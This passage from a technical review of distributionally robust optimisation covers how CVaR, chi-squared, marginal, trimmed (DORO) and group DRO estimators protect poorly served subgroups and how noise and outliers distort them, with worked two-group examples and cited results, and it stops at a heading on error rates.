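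The third simulation replaces the two groups with a continuum. Each case has a value $G$ between 0 and 1, and its coefficients lie a fraction $G$ of the way from $(1, 0.1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The density of $G$ is proportional to $(1-G)^{-1/3}$, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. About 7% of the 1,000 training cases should have a value below 0.1. The researchers measure each model's average loss and its loss on the extreme group with $G=0$, which never occurs in training. Here too, the robust fits lower the extreme group's loss and raise the average loss.

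The minimax fit helps the worst-served group less in this case than with two groups. The average value of $G$ is 0.6, so least squares already lies 40% of the way towards the extreme group. That group's loss above the noise is $0.36D^2$ under least squares and $0.25D^2$ under the minimax fit, while the average rises only from $0.09D^2$ to $0.10D^2$. In the two-group example, least squares gives the same average loss, but the worst-served group's loss is $0.81D^2$. An analyst who saw only the average could not tell the two populations apart, although a large radius would reduce the worst-served group's loss and raise the average loss far more in the two-group population.

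## Noise and outliers mistaken for a subgroup

A person's loss can be large because the model predicts badly for people like them, because their outcome was hard to predict, or because somebody recorded it wrongly. The robust estimator computes its weights from the losses alone, so it gives equally large losses the same extra weight whatever their cause. This is the main objection to using it for hidden subgroups.

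### When the majority is noisier

In the two-group example, extra noise in the majority moves the minimax fit back towards the majority's coefficients, until it reaches them at $t=0$. ERM stays at $t=0.1$ whatever the noise. The table shows how much this raises the error for the 10% minority.

| Majority's extra noise variance | Minimax fit ($t$) | Minority loss above noise, minimax | Minority loss above noise, ERM |
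|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $0.25D^2$ | $0.81D^2$ |
| $0.4D^2$ | 0.30 | $0.49D^2$ | $0.81D^2$ |
| $0.8D^2$ | 0.10 | $0.81D^2$ | $0.81D^2$ |
| $0.9D^2$ | 0.05 | $0.90D^2$ | $0.81D^2$ |
| $D^2$ or more | 0 | $D^2$ | $0.81D^2$ |

Once the gap exceeds $0.8D^2$, the minimax fit gives the minority a higher loss than ERM does. For example, if the majority's noise variance is $D^2$ and the minority has no noise, switching from ERM to the minimax fit lowers the majority's loss from $1.01D^2$ to $D^2$ but raises the minority's by nineteen times as much, from $0.81D^2$ to $D^2$.

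Worst-group loss includes noise that no model can remove. Group labels would not fix this, because an analyst who had them would get the same minimax fit. One alternative is to judge a model by its regret, the excess of its loss over the lowest attainable loss. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) does this for least squares under Wasserstein shifts.

With normal errors, the threshold is a gap of $0.8D^2$ for CVaR at every level and for f-divergences at every radius. At that gap, ERM's errors have the same distribution in both groups, so weighting by loss favors neither group and leaves the fit unchanged. With a larger gap, any amount of robustness moves the fit away from the minority.

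At moderate settings the fit moves only slightly. With noise variance $D^2$ in the majority and none in the minority, CVaR at level 0.1 gives $t\approx0.08$, and only about 7% of the worst-off tenth are minority cases. The bigger problem is the lost protection for the minority, since the same level gives $t\approx0.26$ without noise. Equal noise in both groups also weakens the method. With variance $D^2$ in each, the minimax fit is still $t=0.5$, but CVaR at level 0.1 gives only $t\approx0.15$.

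Recording errors can do more damage because they can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 1% of records contain errors so large that their losses far exceed all the others. CVaR at level 0.1 multiplies the weight of these records by ten, to 10% of the total. With a chi-squared ball of radius 4.5, which also covers every group with a tenth of the population, their weight can reach 31%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, traced DRO's poor results on real data to noise and outliers. They trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were both less accurate than ERM, on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Five times, the researchers then fitted a model by ERM and deleted the 200 training cases with the highest loss, removing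 1,000 of the 5,049 cases in total. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but made DRO inaccurate and unstable again. The label flipping is clearer evidence than the deletions, which may have removed hard but genuine cases along with the errors.

### Why squared error and classification error behave differently

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) explain this sensitivity in general terms in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They prove that any solution of the robust problem also solves, at least to first order, an ordinary ERM problem with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss grows.

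For squared error and the chi-squared divergence, this loss is easy to work out. A case with prediction error $e$ gets weight proportional to $(e^2-\eta)_+$, where $\eta$ is the threshold, and the slope of its squared error is proportional to $e$. The product is the slope of

$$\tfrac14\,(e^2-\eta)_+^2$$

up to a constant. For large errors this grows like the fourth power. An error ten times as large counts about ten thousand times as much, compared with a hundred times under least squares. The fourth power is what pulls the fit towards a badly served minority, and it does the same for a misplaced decimal point. Hu and colleagues accept that the steeper loss can make regression robust to shifts, but warn users to make sure that their datasets contain no outliers.

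In classification the method can fail even on clean data. A classifier's error on each case is either 0 or 1, so the worst-case weights depend only on how many cases it gets wrong. If the error rate is $r$, the chi-squared worst case is

$$r+\sqrt{2\rho\,r(1-r)}$$

until it reaches 100%. This rises with $r$, so minimising the worst case is the same as minimising the ordinary error rate. Take one classifier that is right about the whole majority and wrong about the whole 10% minority, and another that is wrong about 11% of each group. At a radius of 0.5 their worst-case error rates are 40% and 42%, so the robust objective ranks the first classifier as better. Hu and colleagues prove the equivalence for f-divergences in general.

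Training usually uses a smooth substitute for 0-1 error, such as logistic loss, because 0-1 error is too hard to optimise directly. But Hu and colleagues show that if the model can represent any function, DRO with the usual substitutes still leads to the classifier that predicts the most probable class at each input, just as ERM does.

Regression differs from classification because a prediction can lie between two outcomes. Suppose that at some input nine tenths of the outcomes are 0 and one tenth are 1. The most probable class is 0, and a steeper loss doesn't change that. But the best single numerical prediction is 0.1 under squared error and about 0.32 under a pure fourth-power loss, so even a completely flexible regression model shifts its prediction towards the minority outcome when the loss is steeper.

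DRO can still change a classifier. A linear model cannot represent every function, so a steeper loss can shift its boundary, which is how logistic regression with DRO protected a group in the simulations of Hashimoto and colleagues. The results on ordinary datasets are weaker. Hu and colleagues compared linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a radius of 0.5. DRO had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight, and it beat ERM on only two when the class proportions shifted in the worst way within the same radius.

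They conclude that the uncertainty set is too flexible because it lets each case's weight change separately. They propose specifying groups in advance and letting only the groups' shares change, which requires group labels. Cao, Li and colleagues also assume known groups in *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, which studies squared loss with arbitrary label noise.

### Averaging out the noise

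Without group labels, the weights can be tied together through the inputs. The method so far is joint DRO, which reweights input-outcome pairs, so a case can gain weight just because its outcome was unusual. Duchi and colleagues propose marginal DRO, which reweights only the inputs and leaves the distribution of the outcome given the inputs fixed. With a smallest group share of $\alpha$, its objective is

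$$\inf_\eta\left\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid x]-\eta\big)_+\Big]+\eta\right\}$$

This objective applies CVaR to the expected loss given the inputs, whereas joint DRO applies CVaR to the loss itself. This objective is never larger than the joint one.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression line through the origin under absolute loss. The 85% majority has inputs between 0 and 1, a slope of 1 and standard normal noise. The 15% minority has inputs between $-1$ and 0, a slope of $-1$ and no noise. A slope of about 0.67 minimizes average loss. At that slope, the expected loss is a little over 0.8 throughout the majority, nearly all of it from noise, while in the minority it rises from 0 at the origin to 1.67 at $x=-1$. The worst 5% of cases by actual loss all belong to the majority, because enough majority cases have large random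 errors, whereas the worst 5% of inputs by expected loss all belong to the minority.

The average over outcomes removes bad luck, but a region where outcomes are always noisy still has a high expected loss and still attracts weight. The method also depends on the inputs to reveal the group, at least partly. In the running two-group example they reveal nothing. If $x$ is the input whose coefficient differs between the groups and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average noise variance, the expected squared error at $x$ is

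$$\bar\sigma^2+D^2x^2\big[0.9\,t^2+0.1\,(1-t)^2\big]$$

The bracket is smallest at $t=0.1$ for every $x$. Marginal DRO therefore returns the ERM fit at every level and leaves the minority's loss at $0.81D^2$. Joint DRO can help this minority only because it responds to individual outcomes, which also makes it sensitive to noise.

Some users may want to count large errors even when they are due to chance. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) deliberately applies CVaR to the raw loss, so high losses count if there are enough of them, whether they are spread over many kinds of cases or concentrated in one. This suits someone who is harmed by every large error, but it does not reliably identify the groups that the model neglects.

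Marginal DRO needs the expected loss given the inputs, which nobody observes. When an input has several outcomes, such as ratings of one sentence by several annotators, averaging over them gives an estimate, but a loan applicant has only one outcome. The same problem arises in measuring the worst-case loss of a finished model, and *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) corrects for the bias that comes from estimating the expected loss.

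Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the loss and its expected value given the inputs change only at a limited rate as the inputs change. People with similar inputs then have similar expected losses, so their worst-case weights should also be similar. If every record has unique inputs and the weights can vary freely, the worst-case weights can concentrate on single records, and the method reduces to joint DRO.

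With the smoothness limit in place, the dual problem has an intuitive form. Apart from a small floor on the expression in braces, the version that did best in their simulations is

$$\min_{\eta,\,B\ge0}\;\frac1\alpha\left\{\left(\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2\right)^{1/2}+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|\,B_{ij}\right\}+\eta$$

The numbers $B_{ij}$ form a transport plan. Each one moves some loss from case $i$ to case $j$, at a price of $\lambda$ per unit of distance between their inputs. Suppose five people have almost identical inputs and losses of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Sharing the loss among them costs almost nothing and leaves each with 2. If all five have a loss of 10, no neighbour can take any of it cheaply, so the cluster keeps its high loss and its weight. (The square makes the objective an upper bound on the CVaR of the expected loss, which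 is easier to estimate.)

The smoothness constant $\lambda$ controls how far loss can move between cases. At $\lambda=0$ loss moves without restriction, every case ends up with the average loss, and the method is ERM. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, no loss moves and the method becomes joint DRO. Duchi and colleagues choose $\lambda$ on held-out data, and in their simulations marginal DRO did better than joint DRO over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$. The problem remains convex, but the transport plan has one entry for every pair of cases, which is four million for a dataset of 2,000. With many input variables, distance also becomes a poor guide to similarity, which slows the method's convergence.

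An analyst can apply the method to only some of the inputs. For example, to protect people in every region, the analyst could average the loss over everything except location and guard only against changes in location.

The assumption that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in every group suits tasks where annotators produce the outcomes from the inputs. It is doubtful for reoffending, where unrecorded factors such as income and location may affect the outcome and differ between races. Duchi and colleagues allow for such confounders by assuming that knowing them would change the expected loss at any input by at most $\delta$. In the dual problem, this adds a penalty proportional to $\delta$ for each unit of loss moved, regardless of distance. The method is marginal DRO at $\delta=0$ and approaches joint DRO as $\delta$ grows. In a simulation with a hidden confounder, the versions that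 assumed more confounding had lower worst-case losses when the real confounding was stronger.

We cannot determine $\delta$ from the data, because the confounder is unrecorded. In the running example, the confounder is group membership, and its effect on the expected loss under ERM grows with $x^2$, so no finite $\delta$ is large enough if the inputs are normally distributed. A finite $\delta$ would be enough for bounded inputs, but it might be so large that little averaging remains.

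### Discarding the largest losses first

Averaging over neighbours also dilutes a badly recorded outcome, but it doesn't help with an outlier whose inputs are so unusual that it has no neighbours. Zhai and colleagues deal with outliers by assuming that a share $\kappa$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary other distribution. Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), finds the $1-\kappa$ of the data with the lowest robust loss and minimises that loss. In practice, each step computes the losses in a batch, discards the largest fraction $\kappa$ of them and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 1,000 cases, $\kappa=0.02$ and a CVaR level of 0.1, a step ignores the 20 largest losses and averages the next 98.

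The user has to choose $\kappa$, since the real share of bad records is unknown. Zhai and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ must be at least that share, or some outliers will remain and receive extra weight. But if it is too high, it also discards valid records from the people with the largest losses, whom DRO is meant to protect.

The increase in error is easy to calculate in the two-group example without noise or outliers. The next table shows the results of applying CVaR at level 0.1 to the remaining data.

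| Share discarded ($\kappa$) | Share of the minority discarded | Fit ($t$) | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | $0.55D^2$ |
| 1% | 10% | 0.18 | $0.67D^2$ |
| 2% | 20% | 0.13 | $0.76D^2$ |
| 3% | 30% | 0.08 | $0.84D^2$ |
| 5% | 50% | 0.03 | $0.95D^2$ |

Every discarded record belongs to the minority. Discarding 3% of clean data is enough to raise the minority's loss above the $0.81D^2$ it has under ERM.

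Zhai and colleagues do prove a guarantee. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss on the clean data and $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share, then the worst-group loss is at most the larger of three times the CVaR version of the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}}$$

For a 10% group and $\kappa=0.01$, the second term is $3.0\sigma$. A group of that size cannot have an expected loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, or $3.2\sigma$, under any model, so the guarantee is barely tighter than this limit. At $\kappa=0.02$ the term is $4.3\sigma$, which exceeds the limit. The bound is informative only when the contaminated share is less than about a ninth of the group's share.

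The DORO paper also shows that if the loss has a finite fourth moment, contamination raises the CVaR of the DORO solution above the best achievable by an amount of order $\kappa^{3/4}$. For the chi-squared worst case, the order is $\kappa^{1/4}$. No method can improve on either order, so the chi-squared version is inherently more sensitive to contamination.

The experimental results were better than the guarantees suggest. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 54% for ERM, 66% for CVaR and 72% for CVaR with DORO. Accuracy also varied less during training. With the CVaR level fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $\kappa$ increased, and was best at 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues guess is about the real share of bad records. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so the best setting discarded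 more than half as many records as that group contained. The researchers also chose the settings using group labels, which are unavailable when the groups are hidden.

Later work has extended the idea of trimming. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian form of DRO. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extend trimming to survival models, whose losses depend on comparisons between cases and cannot simply be sorted. They prove that their method reduces to trimming followed by CVaR for ordinary losses such as squared error.

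Their simulation has 3,000 training cases: 90% from the majority, 8% from the minority and 2% outliers. They measure how often a model ranks two people's survival correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard model scores about 0.55 for the worse-served group. With CVaR at level 0.1 and no trimming, the score fluctuates widely during training. Trimming 5% of cases steadies it at about 0.70. That 5% is more than twice the true share of outliers, so some genuine cases must have been removed too, but the outliers followed a pattern far from both groups and probably made up much of what was trimmed. On real data with artificial outliers, the gains over chi-squared DRO varied. With linear models and the milder of two robustness settings, worst-group scores rose from 0.574 to 0.613 on breast cancer data but only from 0.626 to 0.631 on a dataset of blood measurements.

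Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO has no proof that its algorithm gets close to the intended solution. They also require that an outlier-robust form of DRO reduce to standard robust estimation when the population does not shift, and argue that DORO's guarantees fail this test. Their own method has an efficient algorithm with error of order $\sqrt\kappa$, but it solves a different problem from that of a hidden subgroup, because it guards against shifts within a Wasserstein ball, which move records instead of reweighting them. It also requires a loss that grows no faster than linearly, such as absolute error, because under squared error the worst case is infinite.

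The size of the losses is not enough to distinguish a minority from a set of errors. *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* warns that existing methods can mistake unusual but valid examples for harmful outliers. Its method first reduces the influence of suspicious examples and then protects against changes in the inputs. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) clusters cases by the gradient of their loss, which gives the direction in which the coefficients would have to move to predict each case better. Members of a minority tend to need similar changes, while outliers mostly need changes unlike those of any group or of each other. Clustering can therefore recover groups that would be mistaken for errors based on the losses alone. But errors with a common cause, such as one clinic's miscalibrated instrument, also require similar changes,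 so they would look like a subgroup too.

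## What changes when the groups are known

When the data include group labels, an analyst doesn't have to guess from individual losses whether badly predicted cases are a minority group or data errors. The analyst can compute each group's average loss, in which random variation among members largely cancels out. A model fitted using these averages is a benchmark for the hidden-group estimator. With labels, the analyst can also compare each group's loss with that group's own baseline, which is impossible when the groups are hidden.

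### Group DRO for least squares

Let group $g$ have $n_g$ cases, with their inputs in the rows of a matrix $A_g$ and their outcomes in a vector $b_g$. Group DRO for regression solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\,\|A_g\theta-b_g\|^2$$

When the groups are known, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them, in any proportions. No mixture can have a higher expected loss than the worst group, so finding the worst case among infinitely many mixtures only requires comparing one loss per group.

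The other groups still affect the fit. As the coefficients move towards those that best fit the group with the highest loss, another group's loss usually rises until the two losses are equal. The solution is then an ordinary least squares fit to some mixture of the tied groups. In the running two-group example with equal noise, that mixture gives each group half the weight.

Group DRO gives every member of a group the same weight, so large random errors in some majority cases cannot reduce the minority's weight. When the groups are equally noisy, the minority's loss under group DRO is $0.25D^2$ above the noise. Under CVaR at level 0.1, this excess is $0.55D^2$ when there is no noise and $0.72D^2$ when both groups have noise variance $D^2$.

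### Three ways to compare groups with unequal noise

Even when group labels are known, unequal noise pulls the minimax fit towards the noisier group's coefficients. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that group DRO returns group $k$'s own coefficients if the noise in that group is at least as large as every other group's total loss at those coefficients.

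Two alternatives subtract a baseline from each group's loss before comparing the groups. Regret subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve in that group:

$$\text{Regret}_g(\theta)=R_g(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_g(\theta')=(\theta-\theta_g)^\top\Sigma_g(\theta-\theta_g)$$

The noise appears in both terms and cancels. Explained variance instead compares the model with one that predicts zero for everybody, after centring the outcomes:

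$$V_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_g[y^2]-R_g(\theta)=2\,\theta^\top\Sigma_g\theta_g-\theta^\top\Sigma_g\theta$$

The noise also cancels when the groups are known, whether an analyst minimises the largest regret or maximises the smallest explained variance. The table applies both targets to the running example, where the coefficients are $(1,1)$ for the majority and $(1,0.1)$ for the minority, and the majority's noise variance exceeds the minority's by $D^2$.

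| Target | Fit ($t$) | Majority loss above noise | Minority loss above noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.1 | $0.01D^2$ | $0.81D^2$ |
| Worst-group loss | 0 | 0 | $D^2$ |
| Largest regret | 0.5 | $0.25D^2$ | $0.25D^2$ |
| Smallest explained variance | 1 | $D^2$ | 0 |

The three robust targets give one fit at each end of the range and one in the middle, so the choice of target matters more here than the choice between ERM and group DRO.

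### Maximin explained variance and its pull towards zero

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, proposed maximising the smallest explained variance. When the inputs have the same covariance $\Sigma$ in every group, the solution has a simple form. Let $H$ be the set of all weighted averages of the groups' coefficient vectors. Then

$$\theta_{\text{maximin}}=\arg\min_{b\in H}\;b^\top\Sigma\,b$$

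This is the point of $H$ closest to zero. To see why, we replace the group's coefficients in the formula for $V_g$ with any $b$ in $H$. The formula is linear in $b$, so its minimum over $H$ equals its minimum over the groups. It is also concave in $\theta$, so we can swap the order of maximising over $\theta$ and minimising over $b$. For a fixed $b$, the best model is $b$ itself, which explains a variance of $b^\top\Sigma b$, so we only need to find the $b$ in $H$ that minimises this variance.

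If the groups disagree enough for $H$ to contain zero, the maximin model predicts zero for everyone. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard this as a useful warning that a single regression may be misleading. In their example with two inputs, the first coefficient is always 1 and the second varies uniformly from $-4$ to 6. Least squares on the pooled data gives $(1,1)$, which explains a variance of 2 on average but does worse than predicting zero whenever the second coefficient is negative. The maximin model is $(1,0)$, which explains a variance of 1 in every group.

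The method suits an analyst who wants a model that never does worse than a constant prediction, or who wants to find associations that hold in every group. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) explains that an input whose coefficient has the same sign in every group has a non-zero maximin coefficient. A non-zero maximin coefficient does not guarantee a common sign, although the paper treats it as evidence of one. For example, if two groups have coefficients $(2,-1)$ and $(1,3)$ and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the maximin model is about $(1.65,0.41)$, even though the second coefficient has opposite signs in the two groups.

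Mo and colleagues object to the special role of zero. If the inputs don't predict the outcome at all in one group, every coefficient in the model is set to zero, however well the inputs predict it in other groups. The solution also depends on how the analyst states the problem. In the running example, suppose $y$ is this year's test score and $x_2$ is last year's. Predicting the improvement, $y-x_2$, instead of $y$ lowers the coefficient on $x_2$ by 1 in both groups, to 0 for the majority and $-0.9$ for the minority. The majority's coefficients are now closer to zero, so the maximin fit switches from the minority's coefficients to the majority's. The other three targets give the same predictions of $y$ either way.

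### Minimax regret

When all groups have the same input covariance $\Sigma$, the fit that minimizes the largest regret across groups is the centre of the smallest ball containing the groups' coefficient vectors, with distance measured by $\Sigma$. This fit does not depend on the noise or the groups' shares. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) points out that group DRO would give the same fit if there were no noise.

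Meinshausen and Bühlmann had considered this target and rejected it. They called it minimising residual variance, but their residuals leave out the noise, so it is the same as regret. They objected that a tiny new group can change the answer drastically. With one input and groups whose slopes are 1 and 2, the regret fit is 1.5 and the maximin fit is 1. A third group with a slope of 10 moves the regret fit to 5.5 and leaves the maximin fit at 1. If the third slope is $-10$, the regret fit moves to $-4$ and the maximin fit only to 0. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the new group. If the group is real, the large move protects it, but if it consists of miscoded records, the move makes the fit worse for everyone else.

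Regret also excludes error that no model could remove. In the example with unequal noise, if the minority has no noise, moving from the worst-group fit to the regret fit raises the highest total loss from $D^2$ to $1.25D^2$. Worst-group loss is the better target when large errors harm people whatever their cause, as with a device that sets drug doses. Regret is better for measuring how much accuracy each group loses by sharing a model with the others.

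Regret can be the better target even when the goal is low total error, if the extra noise affects only the training data. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) tests this by compressing data from five sources to a few dimensions, with noise added to the training data at levels that differed between sources, but not to the test data. Minimising the largest regret gave a lower worst-case reconstruction error than an objective that did not correct for the noise. Nietert and Kuhn prove a related result for Wasserstein shifts, where noise that cancels out of the regret can still inflate the coefficient that ordinary DRO chooses.

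Mo and colleagues compare the four targets on 100 simulated groups of 1,000 cases each, then test the fits on 10,000 new groups. As the noise becomes more unequal, the largest regret rises substantially for group DRO but stays steady for the other methods. Adding the same amount to every group's coefficients destabilises only the maximin fit. Each method does best or nearly best on the measure it optimises, so the regret fit's low regret is expected.

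Mo and colleagues compared the four methods on real data, predicting how long transplanted kidneys would last for 41,799 patients at 100 US centres. All four had a similar largest regret, and pooled least squares did slightly better than the rest. The methods differed clearly only when the researchers altered one centre's data. Adding noise hurt group DRO most, and changing the coefficients hurt least squares and the maximin fit.

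### Between the average and the worst group

An analyst with labels can also choose a compromise between average and worst-group loss. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, raise the group losses to a power before averaging them over $m$ groups:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{g=1}^m\left(\frac{1}{n_g}\|A_g\theta-b_g\|^2\right)^{p/2},\qquad p\ge2$$

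At $p=2$ this is the average of the group losses. As $p$ grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and in the limit the problem becomes group DRO.

The average at $p=2$ counts every group equally, whatever its size. In the two-group example with equal noise, the fit is therefore halfway between the groups for every $p$. Weighting each term by its group's share makes the $p=2$ fit match ERM. Without noise, the weighted fit satisfies $t/(1-t)=9^{-1/(p-1)}$, which gives the following results.

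| Power ($p$) | Fit ($t$) | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ERM) | 0.10 | $0.81D^2$ | $0.09D^2$ |
| 3 | 0.25 | $0.56D^2$ | $0.11D^2$ |
| 4 | 0.32 | $0.46D^2$ | $0.14D^2$ |
| 10 | 0.44 | $0.31D^2$ | $0.21D^2$ |
| Infinite | 0.50 | $0.25D^2$ | $0.25D^2$ |

Small changes in $p$ cover most of the range, whereas CVaR reaches $t=0.4$ only by ignoring 99% of the population. The powers apply to total loss, so a large $p$ favours the noisiest group, as group DRO does.

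Manoj and Patel advise solving the worst-group problem directly once $p$ exceeds about $\log_2 m$, which is between 5 and 6 for 50 groups. At that power, the worst group's root-mean-square error is at most twice the lowest achievable. Its squared error can still be up to four times the lowest achievable, so the fit can differ noticeably from the worst-group solution.

Their algorithm relies on weighted least squares being easy to solve. The worst-group loss has kinks where the worst group changes, so the algorithm replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, then repeatedly finds the best coefficients within a small region around the current ones. The region's shape matters because a step that barely changes one group's predictions may greatly change another's. Block Lewis weights, one number for each group, determine the shape. These weights define a single weighted least squares problem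 whose root loss stays within a factor of about $\sqrt{2(r+1)}$ of the worst group's, where $r$ is the rank of the data (at most the number of coefficients).

Each step requires solving linear systems like those in a weighted least squares fit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of systems needed to get within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-group root-mean-square error is

$$\min(r,m)^{1/3}\,\varepsilon^{-2/3}$$

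The standard alternative, an interior-point method, has a bound of about $\sqrt m\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Duplicating every group 100 times multiplies that bound by ten, even though the problem hasn't changed. The new bound stops growing once there are more groups than coefficients. The interior-point method is better for very precise solutions, because ten times the accuracy multiplies the new bound by about 4.6. For a finite $p$, the count grows as $\min(r,m)^{(p-2)/(3p-2)}$ and depends only logarithmically on $\varepsilon$. The exponent is zero at $p=2$, where one least squares fit is enough, and approaches one third as $p$ grows.

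The experiments cover only the worst-group problem. In a simulation with 100 groups, five of them designed to be difficult, the interior-point method reached the lowest loss. The new method kept improving, while gradient methods stalled. Manoj and Patel then predicted the logarithm of income from ten inputs for 200 workers in each of 51 US regions (the states and Puerto Rico). Their method came within 1% of the optimum in 19 milliseconds, compared with 66 for the interior-point method. Their method was equally fast with an ordinary round region, so the experiment gives little evidence that the Lewis weights help.

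On the income data, least squares had an average loss of 108.2 and a loss of 138.1 in California, the region with the highest loss. Group DRO brought every region's loss to between about 107 and 114 and raised the average only to about 112. These losses are implausibly high for log incomes, which typically differ between workers by around one unit. Log incomes average a little over 10, and the square of 10.4 is about 108, so the model probably had no constant term. If so, that omission may explain much of the difference between regions, and an analyst could fix it without any robust method.

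### When some of the labels are missing

Often only some records include group membership. *BARACK* (2022) trains a classifier on those records, uses it to predict the group of each remaining record, and runs group DRO with the predicted groups. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the predictions as probabilities, so an ambiguous record counts partly towards each group.

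In the running example, outcomes carry information about group membership that the inputs lack. The groups' expected outcomes differ by $0.9|x_2|$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In about two thirds of cases the difference is more than four standard deviations, so a few labelled records would be enough to assign most of the others to their groups. If the noise variance were as large as $D^2$, most guesses would be little better than guesses based on the group shares alone.

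*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) takes a more cautious approach than guessing the groups. It considers every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with what the analyst knows, and minimises the loss under the worst one. If the true assignment is among them, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss. CVaR at level 0.1 is the extreme case, in which the analyst knows only that the minority makes up 10% of the population. Each group label rules out some assignments and brings the bound closer to the group DRO objective.

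Sometimes membership is known but few members of a group have recorded outcomes. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024) give an example in *Semi-supervised Group DRO* with 20 input variables and no noise. Two large groups have opposite coefficients. A third group shares the coefficients of one of them, but its inputs have a much larger variance, say 100. The lowest possible worst-group loss is then about 3.3. With fewer than 20 outcomes from the third group, group DRO can fit all of them perfectly and still predict badly for the rest of that group. Ignoring the third group gives a model that predicts zero, with a loss of 100 on that group.

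Awasthi and colleagues' method fits a model to each large group and checks which one best predicts the few outcomes from the small group. It uses that model to fill in the small group's missing outcomes, then minimises the largest regret. They use regret because groups with little data also tend to have noisier outcomes. In the example, one outcome is enough to choose the right model. In general, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, not with the number of coefficients. The method needs some large group's model to work well for the small group too, so it can't help a minority whose coefficients are unlike those of any large group.

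An analyst may also know the inputs of the people the model will serve, but not their outcomes. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold those inputs fixed and guard only against the worst mixture of the groups' input-outcome relationships. They study classification, but the idea also changes a regression fit. When the minority's inputs have nine times the majority's variance, ordinary group DRO gives $t=0.75$. If the future population's inputs have the same spread in both groups, holding them fixed returns $t$ to 0.5.

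### Shifts inside a known group

Group DRO treats each group's training data as representative of that group, which is doubtful when the group is small. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the group shares vary freely and each group's distribution move within a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$. A group of 100 people therefore gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives group DRO.

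For linear regression the effect is easy to calculate. If the inputs can move by at most $\varepsilon_g$ and the outcomes stay fixed, the worst move increases every prediction error by $\varepsilon_g\|\theta\|$ in absolute value. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\big(|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+\varepsilon_g\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

This penalises large coefficients, most heavily when a small group is the worst-served.

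Jo and colleagues tested their method on image classification with neural networks, moving points in the network's internal representation instead of the raw images. In one task, recognising blond hair, none of the blond men in the training photographs wore glasses, but all of those in the test photographs did. Worst-group accuracy was 60% for group DRO and 72% for the hierarchical method, but the hierarchical method's average accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On the original, unshifted data, the two methods were within about one point of each other.

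A Wasserstein ball suits this test because the training photographs include no blond men with glasses, and reweighting can't add any. An f-divergence ball within each group would be better for a neglected subgroup inside a known group, although it would again be sensitive to noise and outliers.

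## The price in data

The robust estimator bases its fit mainly on the cases with the largest losses, so it uses much less of a sample than least squares does. CVaR at level 0.01, computed from 1,000 cases, is the average of the ten largest losses. If prediction errors are normal with variance 1, the mean squared error is 1, with a standard error of about 0.045. The CVaR is about 8.4, with a standard error of about 0.8. Reducing the CVaR's standard error to 0.045 would take more than 300,000 cases.

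A chi-squared radius has a similar effect. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted cases whose average would be as precise as the weighted average, if all cases are equally variable. When the worst-case weights lie at the full radius $\rho$, it equals $n/(1+2\rho)$. For 1,000 cases, this is 833 at a radius of 0.1, 100 at 4.5 and 10 at 49.5.

### How fast the error shrinks

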